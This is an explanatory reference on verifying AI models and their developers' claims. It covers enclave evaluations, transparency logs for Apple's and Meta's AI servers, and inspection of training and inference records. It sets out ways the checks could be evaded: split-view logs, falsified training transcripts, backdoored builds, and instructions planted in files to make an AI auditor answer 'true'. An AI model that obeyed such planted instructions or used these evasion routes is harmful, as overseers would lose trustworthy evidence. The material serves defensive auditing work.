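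Until the copy opens, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with the published hash produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, explains that producing such proofs has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model. The gap has narrowed over the past two years, and real-time proofs for the largest models may become possible in the coming years. Developers also have reason to want this kind of evidence, because it would expose an insider who tampered with a model. The report quotes a public commitment by Anthropic to build a prototype that signs a model's outputs so others can trace them to a specific set of weights.

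### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation inside an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it double-blind because Google couldn't see the test prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. The main aim was to keep the prompts out of future training data, since a model that has seen a test can get an inflated score. Google's partners were AVERI, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and OpenMined, a non-profit whose PySyft software coordinated the exchange.

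*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Google supplied the weights and the code for running them. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve set of MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. The enclave for AVERI's test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100 chip. The Singapore institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

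In the enclave design that Trask and colleagues describe, each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The processor then signs the hashes with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. Each party supplies a fresh random value, so that nobody can reuse old signed hashes, and compares the hashes with the expected ones before sending any data. A match shows that the expected software is running on genuine hardware with encrypted memory.

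The pilot protected the test but didn't show which model the enclave had loaded. Google sent the weights in separately, and Trask and colleagues don't report a hash of them or any evidence that Google's customers were using the same weights, so the pilot didn't link the test to the released model.

The Gemini pilot's main achievement was to protect assets that both sides wanted to keep secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial, in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, that used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a public dataset). Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argued that the 2024 approach could be used at scale immediately. The Gemini pilot suggests that this was optimistic. Trask and colleagues reported a computing overhead of less than 5%, but found that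 legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. They published no safety scores, so the public cannot learn from the pilot how safely Gemini answered.

AVERI also had to take much on trust. In the full design, each side may hide parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Google's code relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted the setup without being able to inspect or check all of the code. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because private signing keys go into each build. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

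This last weakness is serious. Trask and colleagues argue that data in an enclave stays secret unless the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, which wasn't supposed to see the prompts. A stricter test would use another company's cloud and an independent service to verify the attestation.

Two additions would link such an evaluation to a released model. First, the enclave would hash the weights as it loaded them and include that hash in the signed results. Second, the public service would also run in enclaves and sign each answer with a key tied to the hash of the weights in use, much as Ristea and Mavroudis propose. A customer could then check whether the two hashes match. Ristea and Mavroudis caution that this requires the provider's cooperation and a key management system that AI services don't yet have. Customers would also need to know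 what the server software does, and public logs of that software can help establish this.

### Opening a commitment inside an enclave

With an enclave, the auditor can check a commitment and learn an agreed fact about the document behind it without reading the document. Suppose the developer is willing to reveal only whether its model scored below 40%. The procedure could be:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a short program, and both inspect its code.
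2. They start the program in an enclave, and each checks the attestation.
3. The developer sends the report and the nonce to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
4. The program recomputes the hash. If it differs from the published commitment C, the program stops.
5. If the hashes match, the program finds the score and returns a signed "yes" or "no".
6. The enclave shuts down and erases its memory.

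Without the fourth step, the developer could load a different report.

Under this arrangement, a developer might agree to answer questions about documents it would never hand over. However, the auditor loses the chance to notice anything that nobody thought to ask about. For example, the program would return "yes" for the reassuring score in paragraph 58 of the redacted report discussed earlier, even if paragraph 60 showed that the test was faulty.

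Harack suggests a version for countries that don't trust each other's hardware. One country would commit to its data while running a computation, and later bring the data to a secure data centre that both countries oversee. The agreed checks would run there, and the commitments would show whether the country had brought the original data.

### Agentic Witnessing

An AI system inside the enclave could follow up on what it reads, which a fixed program cannot do. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes such a system, developed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Before the audit, the owner of a set of files hashes each one and signs the list of hashes. An AI auditor in the enclave can then search and read the files. It checks each file it reads against the list and aborts the audit if the hashes differ, so the owner cannot rewrite a file in response to a question. The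 owner and the auditor also keep a signed chain of hashes covering everything that passes between them.

A second AI system asks the auditor questions on behalf of the outside party. A filter allows only four answers: true, false, unsure and error. Each answer therefore reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. A session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, which is far too few to reconstruct a model's weights or even a 256-bit key.

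The limit doesn't protect short secrets, though. A questioner could ask whether a test score is above 50%, then whether it is above 25%, and keep halving the range. Ten questions are enough to find any of the 1,001 possible scores, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Rowstron mentions that the system could let the owner approve each question first, which would help.

Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the public code as private. When asked whether the code implemented what the paper described, the system answered yes for 18 papers, partly for two and no for one. When Rowstron paired each codebase with a wrong paper, it answered no in all 21 cases. The audits took 20 to 85 minutes and 23 to 54 questions, so some would need more than one 40-question session.

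The system did less well on three questions that were more subjective: whether the code was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Of the 63 answers to these questions, 18 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers, although the code was the same. Answers from Gemini CLI, a coding assistant with full access to the files, differed from 11 of the system's 105 answers, all on these three questions. For example, the system rated the code for a project called StreamBox as complete, but Gemini CLI found that its source files were empty skeletons. Agreement between the two is weak evidence that an answer is right, because both used the same Gemini model. Rowstron did not check every answer by hand.

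The experiment didn't fully test the privacy protections. Rowstron's computer lacked a suitable enclave, so he used an emulation, and the auditor sent file contents to Google's remote Gemini service. Better protection is already possible for smaller models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) runs language models on private text from several parties using a real H100 in confidential mode, with attestation of the processor and the graphics chip.

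A dishonest owner could also hide instructions in its files telling the AI auditor to answer "true". Rowstron concedes that the system cannot reliably prevent this and relies on deterrence. The owner has to plant the instructions before the audit starts, and the signed record preserves the evidence. But the enclave encrypts the detailed log so that only the owner can read it. The questioner can ask the auditor whether the files contain such instructions, but an auditor that is already following them may not answer reliably. The deterrent therefore works only if a court or regulator can make the owner decrypt the log.

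### Trusting the hardware

Enclaves shift much of the trust from the developer to the chip manufacturer. The key that signs an attestation comes from secrets that the manufacturer builds into the chip. Anyone who obtained those secrets, or the keys the manufacturer uses to certify its chips, could sign a false statement about what an enclave was running.

People with physical access to the chips may also attack the enclave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards enclaves that run fast but give up resistance to physical attack, and concludes that users must judge an enclave's surroundings separately from its attestation. This is a problem for audits because the building may belong to a developer or cloud provider that the auditor doesn't fully trust. The AViD report recommends enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. Harack considers current enclaves probably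 good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

Very large models are difficult to fit into enclaves. Storing 2 terabytes of weights takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts neither its memory nor the direct links between chips. The newer Blackwell chips do encrypt those links, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. Speed is a smaller problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Still, the AViD report found in May 2026 that enclaves were generally not yet practical for the most powerful models at scale. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of machines.

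### What the identity should cover

A hash of the weights alone would miss many changes that affect safety. A developer could remove a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, and the hash would stay the same. The identity should therefore cover a list of components, such as this one with shortened hashes:

```
weights           5d0e...
system prompt     c7a1...
filters           18f4...
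tools             e92b...
server software   40d6...
```

The developer can hash the whole list to get a single identity. The separate lines let an auditor see which component changed without seeing its contents. The system prompt needs a nonce, because it may be easy to guess. If some users get a different prompt or filter, the service should attach the identity to each answer, since the model's name won't show which version the user received. A developer can't commit to everything. It can commit to the code of a web search tool, for example, but not to the pages the tool will find next month.

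The more components the identity covers, the more often it changes. Correcting a typo in the system prompt produces a new hash, and strictly speaking nobody has evaluated the new system. An auditor could decide how much to retest based on which component changed. New weights would require the full evaluation, while a new prompt, filter or tool might need only a shorter set of safety tests. If only the server software changed, the auditor could rerun a sample of earlier prompts and investigate any noticeable differences in the answers.

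An ordinary benchmark becomes less useful with repeated testing, because each test gives the developer another chance to learn the questions. If the enclave works as intended, evaluators can test every new version with the same secret prompts, and the scores remain comparable.

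## Public logs of the software on private AI servers

Apple and Meta already run AI services in which a user's phone checks the hash of a server's software before sending the server any private data. The companies designed these checks to protect privacy, but the same method could help link a safety evaluation to the released model.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone or Mac. A server has to decrypt a request to answer it, so the user needs some assurance about what the server's software will do with the text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system in June 2024, describes a procedure with five main steps:

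1. Apple finishes a software release and computes hashes of all its code.
2. It enters the hashes in a public append-only log.
3. Each server provides a remote attestation of the software it is running, together with a public key.
4. The user's device compares the attested hashes with the log, and encrypts the request only for servers whose software is listed there.
5. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of the log entry, or once the relevant software updates are available, if that is sooner. Researchers can hash the published files and compare the results with the log.

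The log entry is a hash commitment, and publishing the software opens it. Apple therefore cannot run a release that copies users' requests and later show researchers a different one that doesn't. Apple could still run the copying release for up to 90 days before any outsider could examine it, so the log works mainly as a deterrent.

This commitment is stronger than those in Anthropic's vulnerability ledger, because Anthropic can leave a finding out of its ledger and still make full use of it. If Apple leaves a release out of its log, users' devices won't encrypt requests for the servers running it, so those servers can't handle users' requests. Apple therefore has to log every release it wants to use, which does much to make the log complete.

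However, Apple also writes the software that makes the check on the user's device. It could issue an update that skips the check, but the update would then be on customers' phones, where researchers could look for the change.

### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp's Private Processing lets users ask an AI model to summarise unread messages or suggest wording without giving Meta access to the messages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated 20 October 2026) describes a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

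Before releasing software to its servers, Meta archives a copy and sends Cloudflare the hash. Cloudflare adds the hash to the log with a timestamp and returns a signature. The server presents this signature with its attestation. The WhatsApp app has Cloudflare's public key built in and closes the connection if it can't verify the signature. The app checks the first server it reaches, and that server checks the servers that run the models.

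Log entries also expire, after weeks for the basic server software and months for models. Without expiry, an insider could reinstall an old release with a known security flaw, and phones would accept it because its hash was still in the log. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) describe this attack in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, an audit that Meta commissioned from the security company Trail of Bits. For urgent cases, Meta publishes a list of revoked releases every three hours.

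Apple publishes its server software for anyone to download, while Meta releases its software to "eligible researchers". Meta also logs hashes of its models and system prompts but keeps the files private, so outsiders can see that a model has changed but not how.

### Certificate Transparency

The method comes from Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for websites' certificates. Many organisations can issue certificates, and a careless or hacked one could give an impostor a valid certificate for a bank's website without the bank's knowledge. With public logs, the bank can search for certificates in its own name. Laurie and colleagues write that browsers should eventually refuse certificates that are not in a log, which would force issuers to log every certificate.

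In September 2015, Google found an entry in the logs for a google.com certificate it had never requested. The security company Symantec had issued the certificate during an internal test. The logs exposed the mistake within days, though they didn't prevent it.

As Sachde explains on a personal blog, browsers rely on log operators' signed promises that a certificate will be logged, rather than looking up every certificate in a log. They require promises from two logs in case one operator is dishonest. Apple only approves logs that add certificates within 24 hours of promising to. Its rules also forbid operators to show different people conflicting versions of a log, which is called a split view.

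### Two histories of one log

Suppose a log has six entries, one for each release of a company's server software. The company wants to read some users' messages, so it builds an alternative sixth release, X6, that secretly copies them. If the company controls the log, it can keep two versions:

```
shown to researchers:   R1  R2  R3  R4  R5  R6    root 8c1f...
shown to some phones:   R1  R2  R3  R4  R5  X6    root e47a...
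```

Both versions are Merkle trees with properly signed roots. A phone that connects to a server running X6 gets a valid inclusion proof leading to the root e47a, so it sends the user's messages. Researchers download R6, hash it, find it in their version and see nothing wrong with it. The company has done this without breaking the hash function or forging a signature.

A consistency proof limits this trick. It shows that a newer version of a log contains everything in an older version, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. Suppose the log grows to eight entries, so that it has the same shape as the tree of eight transcripts near the start of this reference. The proof consists of three hashes, N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8. A researcher who saved the old root uses them to compute both roots (leaving out the one-byte prefixes here):

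```
old root (6 entries) = H(N1-4 || N5-6)
new root (8 entries) = H(N1-4 || H(N5-6 || N7-8))
```

If the first result matches the saved root and the second matches the new one, nobody has altered the first six entries. To move a phone that saved e47a onto the researchers' version, the company would need a value of N5-6 that fits both histories. Because one history has R6 where the other has X6, the company would have to find a hash collision to get such a value.

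The company therefore has to keep the two groups apart as long as the phones remember the old root. It can do this by extending each history separately, so that each passes its own consistency checks. IETF's *Key Transparency* (2023), a draft from the internet's main standards body, calls this a "forked view" and says people can easily detect it by communicating outside the system. If a user and a researcher compare their roots for six entries, they will find 8c1f and e47a, both signed by the same operator. They can publish the two signatures as proof of cheating.

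The comparison requires data from users' phones. Meta's white paper describes a transparency report in WhatsApp. Apple's security guide covers a similar report on Apple devices, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. Few users are likely to send these reports to researchers, but neither company can know in advance which users will. Apple and Meta also route requests through another company's relay to hide users' internet addresses, which makes it harder to show a false history to a particular person.

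### Independent witnesses

Witnesses can make the comparison routine. A witness is an organisation that stores the size and root of the latest version of the log it has seen. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Phones and researchers then reject any root without enough witness signatures. The work takes few resources because a witness doesn't need to examine the software or store the whole log.

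Suppose there are five witnesses and every root needs three signatures. Two conflicting roots need six signatures, so at least one witness must break the rules by signing both. With n witnesses and a threshold of t signatures, at least 2t − n witnesses must do so. Raising the threshold to four increases that minimum from one to three, but then no new release can go into service while two witnesses are offline.

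A commenter in the October 2024 Hacker News thread *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* asked Apple to add witness signatures to its log. Apple didn't mention witnesses in its announcement of the research tools that month or in its June 2026 announcement about expanding Private Cloud Compute.

Apple says the PCC log stores its entries in a similar way to the log behind iMessage Contact Key Verification, a feature that helps users detect impostors. According to Apple's *Advancing iMessage security*, users' devices verify the iMessage log's consistency proofs and can detect split views. The similarity in storage isn't evidence that devices make the same checks for PCC. Researchers can use Apple's tools to check the PCC log's consistency, but they would need a root from a user's device to tell whether users see the same history.

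### A log held by another company

Meta's arrangement with Cloudflare protects against a split view in a different way. Phones accept only hashes that Cloudflare has signed, so Meta can't give them a false history on its own. Researchers can fetch the list of signed entries directly from Cloudflare.

Hess and colleagues found a way around this safeguard before the service launched. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored, and phones didn't check which log a signature came from. Even if Cloudflare acted honestly, a Meta engineer could have put the hash of a malicious release in a test log, and phones would have accepted the release while researchers watched the main log. Meta fixed the flaw, and phones now accept only entries from the right log.

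A more basic weakness remains if Cloudflare and Meta collude. Cloudflare signs the log in numbered stages called epochs, but Hess and colleagues found that no epoch depended on the one before it. Cloudflare could therefore show a researcher one hash for epoch 50 today and show another researcher a different hash next year, without having to change epoch 51. The researchers would discover this only by comparing their hashes for every epoch.

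Hess and colleagues recommended including each epoch's digest in the next:

D(51) = SHA-256(D(50), T(51))

Here D is the digest for an epoch and T is the new material in that epoch. Changing epoch 50 would then change every later digest, so two researchers whose latest digests matched would know they had the same history. The longer-term recommendation was a Merkle tree, which allows short consistency proofs.

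They rated the problem informational because collusion was outside the scope of the audit. Meta replied that an attack would require two separate parties, and that future versions would allow cryptographic verification. Its October 2026 white paper still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party" that isn't based on a Merkle tree. Meta calls this log append-only, but that depends more on Cloudflare's honesty than on cryptography.

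### What outside reviewers could inspect

Meta gave the Trail of Bits team full access to the source code and working servers. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025 and reported 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fully fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four, and left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. A second security company, NCC Group, reported 21 problems in its own audit, according to heise online's *WhatsApp's AI writing help promises maximum data protection*.

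The Trail of Bits team did not test physical attacks on the servers. It also did not review Cloudflare's monitoring software or the chip makers' firmware, or fully analyse the open-source software that runs the language model. Meta's log therefore depends partly on components that the team did not examine.

A log identifies the machine code on a server, but people write and review software as source code. Outsiders can match the two only if the build is reproducible. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's builds weren't reproducible, and warned that one altered instruction could create a backdoor.

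In their example, an engineer alters the program that starts the server so that it checks only the first 4 bytes of another component's 32-byte hash. The altered program behaves normally in tests, and its own hash goes into the public log. The engineer then needs only about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts to make a malicious component that passes the check. Meta has since automated its builds and recorded where each program comes from, and says it is working towards reproducibility.

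Apple gave auditors and selected researchers access to PCC before opening its tools to everyone in October 2024. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can download each release, run it in a simulated server on a Mac and modify it to look for flaws. They can read the source code of certain key components but have to analyse the rest as machine code. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks and $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

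The accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined Apple's controls over another part of PCC, the provisioning system, for the period from May 2025 to April 2026. Its report is included in Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). Such a report can support Apple's account of how it manages the system, but it doesn't replace a search for flaws in the software.

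In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software there too, give researchers access to live servers, and keep an append-only ledger of the hardware. It says the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google have built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

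flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that PCC has no reproducible build, so outsiders can't confirm that the published source code is what runs. The objection is reasonable, though researchers can still examine the published machine code. The post is wrong to say that Trail of Bits audited "the same stack" at WhatsApp, because WhatsApp's enclaves use AMD processors and PCC's in Google's data centres use Intel ones.

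### Which program ran, and whether it is safe

Even a genuine attestation can omit part of what a server is running. The Trail of Bits team found that WhatsApp's servers loaded a settings file after the hardware had computed the software's hash. A malicious insider could have added a setting that told the server to load extra code, and the attestation would still have matched the log. The hash also left out tables that describe the server's hardware to its operating system. An attacker could have added a fake device to those tables to gain access to protected memory. Meta now restricts the settings and checks the tables as the server starts.

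Hess and colleagues found a similar gap in the hashes of private files. Meta hashed the contents of each file, sorted the results by filename and hashed them together, but left out the filenames. An insider could therefore rename files without changing the final hash, as long as their order stayed the same. The insider could then replace a prompt or a model with a file that reviewers had ignored. The audit's summary lists this problem as resolved, but the detailed entry marks it unresolved and quotes Meta as still considering longer-term fixes.

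If the hash covers everything that affects the server, an auditor knows which program ran, but the program may still have a flaw that leaks messages. Finding such flaws takes skilled people, time and access to the code. Users may not realize that a publicly logged program can still be unsafe. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports a study in which greater transparency made people more comfortable sharing personal data, although some misunderstood what transparency meant.

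A program that keeps every message private can still run a model that gives dangerous answers, and an auditor has to test the model to find out. The WhatsApp app already refuses software that isn't in Cloudflare's log. Since Meta already logs a hash of its model, the app could also refuse any model without a signed test report that contains the same hash.

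## Records of training and inference kept for inspectors

A public log can show which software a server is running, but not how a model was trained or what work it does each day. A government that limits the computing power a developer may use to train one model, or bans certain uses, would want inspectors to check compliance. But the full records contain trade secrets and customers' messages, and repeating all the computation would take as much hardware as doing it the first time. Several researchers therefore propose that developers keep the records themselves, give inspectors only hashes of them, and later re-run a small sample of the work under supervision.

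### Snapshots from the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early version of this idea for training. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and each chip holds a piece of the model's weights in its memory. Shavit's procedure has five steps:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip briefly pauses the work, copies the weights in the chip's memory and hashes the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectors trust. The developer stores the copy.
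2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals).
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer gives the inspectors a hashed version of the transcript that it says led to that snapshot.
5. The developer loads the real transcript onto a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the transcript against the hashes, re-runs parts of the training and tests whether the run broke any rules.

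The snapshots have to come at random moments because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run, because its snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers that a different training run would almost certainly not reproduce. Suppose the limit is about 10²⁵ operations, and a developer with 100,000 chips secretly does twice that. Shavit calculates that if each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, inspecting 771 chips a year, or about 64 a month, gives a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. A limit about 30 times lower, at the scale of GPT-3, would require 24,300 inspections a year.

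Shavit presented the proposal as a design with open problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Chips also run other workloads, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to distinguish these workloads from training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the logging of weights on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

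### Re-running a segment

As with any commitment, a matching hash does not show that the transcript is true. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger of hashes linking a dataset to a trained model, but acknowledges that auditors cannot tell from the ledger whether the developer trained the model correctly.

Re-running provides the missing evidence. The inspectors load one checkpoint, train on the data that the developer says came next, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If W4 and W5 are the reported checkpoints and V5 is the result of the re-run, they compute

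```
error = distance(V5, W5) / average of distance(V5, W4) and distance(W5, W4)
```

If the weights moved about 10 units during the segment and the re-run ended 0.2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 2%. The inspectors accept the segment if the error is no larger than honest repetitions of the same training would produce.

A dishonest developer could still invent a history in which every segment passes. In the simplest case, it claims that the finished weights were the random starting point and that no training had happened yet. Shavit proposes requiring starting weights that anyone can regenerate from a short random seed. The developer would also commit to its data and settings before training starts. It could not design a false history that ends at a particular snapshot, because that snapshot would not exist when it made the commitment.

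Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned this into a specific rule. The developer hashes every item in its dataset, joins the hashes to a random number and hashes the result. The final hash is the seed for the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes a single character of the dataset, the seed changes, and the new order no longer fits the checkpoints.

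### Catching false transcripts

Re-running is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test to apply to every segment. They used the fact that a language model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For each passage they computed

```
memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on this passage
```

where loss measures how badly the model predicts. In an honest transcript, memorisation should be highest at the checkpoint immediately after the passage's segment, then fade.

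They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The expected pattern appeared in these checkpoints and in the public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models whose makers had published the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million.

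Choi and colleagues then simulated four kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | What the developer does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, hiding the second run's early data | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier segments after the join |
| Interpolation | Fills the jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints had not memorised their own segments |
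| Addition | Trains on extra data without declaring it | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by a re-run |
| Subtraction | Claims to have used data that it skipped | Too little memorisation in the segment, which a re-run could confirm |

The addition test added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% of computer code to a single segment. The memorisation test missed both, because inspectors can't test for passages they don't know about. Subtraction matters partly because it can hide addition. If the developer skips as much declared data as it secretly adds, the weights may not change by a suspicious amount.

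Checking 1% of the data with the new tests took 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any re-running of training segments. Re-running one of GPT-2's 18 segments would take another 5.6%, and three segments chosen at random would have a one-in-six chance of including a particular altered one.

The tests would not catch a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so Choi and colleagues say the tests cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). A developer could also make small direct edits to the weights, misreport its settings or combine several tricks. These gaps are serious for safety audits, because an inspector may care more about a small set of dangerous documents than about the billions of other tokens.

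### What has changed since 2023

Choi and colleagues accepted approximate matches because they believed hardware noise made exact repetition impossible. Newer work suggests developers can remove most of this noise. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), report exactly repeatable training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, with an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2%. With exact repetition, a re-run would expose even a tiny edit to the weights if the inspectors chose the right segment. Exact repetition is harder for larger models. One common way of splitting each layer among several chips loses 64% to 89% of the bandwidth between them when the developer uses existing software to force exact results.

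Other researchers have extended the approach beyond training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines partial re-running with constraints that rule out alternative explanations for the same result. One constraint requires any model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. A developer could still train a model on hidden chips, but could not deploy it at scale on monitored chips without explaining where the weights came from.

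Changes in training have also made inspection harder. The seed rule requires the developer to know its data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data as it trains. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly depend on reinforcement learning and on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Their proposal does not yet cover either.

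### Taps on the network cables

A data centre that serves customers performs billions of short computations a day. Inspectors might want to know whether these came from an approved model or whether a developer was secretly training a new one. Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), describes how rival countries could check this without showing each other their data. This section calls the paper's "prover" the developer and its "verifier" the inspectors.

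1. The inspectors install network taps on the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside. A tap is a device that copies passing traffic. It hashes the traffic in small batches and signs the hashes.
2. The signed hashes go to both sides, and each side records when they arrive. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is not leaking anything else.
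3. The developer stores the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it exactly. It also keeps a list of what each group of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
5. The developer supplies the matching traffic to a sealed environment inside its own data centre. This contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party.
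6. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, re-runs the model and tests whether the work complied with the rules. If all three agree, the environment releases a short verdict.

In most of the earlier cases, the developer wrote the file itself, so it could enter a false score before hashing the file. This arrangement largely prevents that because the inspectors' device hashes the traffic as it leaves the servers. If a server sends the answer "34.5", the developer cannot commit to "4.5" instead.

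However, the tap can't show which model produced the answer, so the clusters have to re-run the computation. They also withhold the claimed answer from the hardware that does the heavy computation, so a compromised chip can't copy it. Because the hashes protect old traffic from alteration, inspectors can re-examine it with better software if they later learn of a new way to cheat.

Network taps are an established technology. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. But Cankaya's complete system is still a proposal, and it depends on guards, inspections and sealed cables. Inspectors also need an explanation for nearly all the traffic leaving the servers, including maintenance sessions and file transfers, because any unexplained traffic could carry hidden results. Cankaya lists whether they can get one as an open question.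 Training adds another difficulty because the chips exchange far more data with one another than they send outside. The taps would have to surround a whole training cluster or handle its much faster internal links.

### How many records to check

If 1% of the records are false, each random check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

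1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95.1%

Cankaya gives the results for other sample sizes:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. Repeating the checks also makes detection more likely. A developer that falsifies 0.1% of its records has about a 74% chance of escaping detection in one day of 300 checks, but only a 5% chance over ten such days. This favours the inspectors if the developer cares about its reputation, because they have to catch it only once.

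The calculation assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks detect false records only half the time, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of finding at least one when 1% of the records are false (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78).

Sampling is also much better at detecting widespread cheating than rare events. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, 1 per cent of which is 170 million. If the developer hid a single request, perhaps for help with a biological weapon, 300 random checks would have about a 1 in 57 million chance of including it.

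### Choosing the sample after the commitment

The inspectors must choose which 300 records to open only after they have the hashes. If the developer knew the choice in advance, it could do that work honestly and falsify everything else. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing companies that serve language models, applies the same principle to individual customers. The auditor sends requests like any other customer and reveals who it is only after receiving the answers and accompanying commitments.

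The developer must not be able to influence which records are opened either. Suppose the parties save time by letting the Merkle root determine the sample. A developer with 1% false records could then change one nonce, compute a new root and check the new sample, repeating this until a sample missed all the false records. Each sample has a 4.9% chance of missing them, so this would take about 20 attempts on average. Inspectors can prevent this by adding a random value of their own after the root is fixed. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the auditor signs the end of the chain of hashes before opening the random seed for the audit.

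### When honest re-runs disagree

A re-run may fail to match the developer's records because the developer lied, a software bug occurred, or a memory chip was faulty. If honest re-runs failed 1% of the time, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms. Falsifying 1% of the records would produce about the same number of mismatches, so a developer that cheated could blame the equipment.

Cankaya's method of exact re-runs, discussed earlier, removes much of this ambiguity if the developer records its setup and how many requests the chips processed together. The contents of the other requests made no difference in the experiments, so inspectors can repeat one customer's request without seeing anyone else's.

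Rounding errors vary with the kind of chip and with major software updates, so a mismatch may show that a developer misreported its equipment or processed more requests than it declared. Exact matching also stops a developer from hiding messages in small variations that inspectors would otherwise dismiss as noise.

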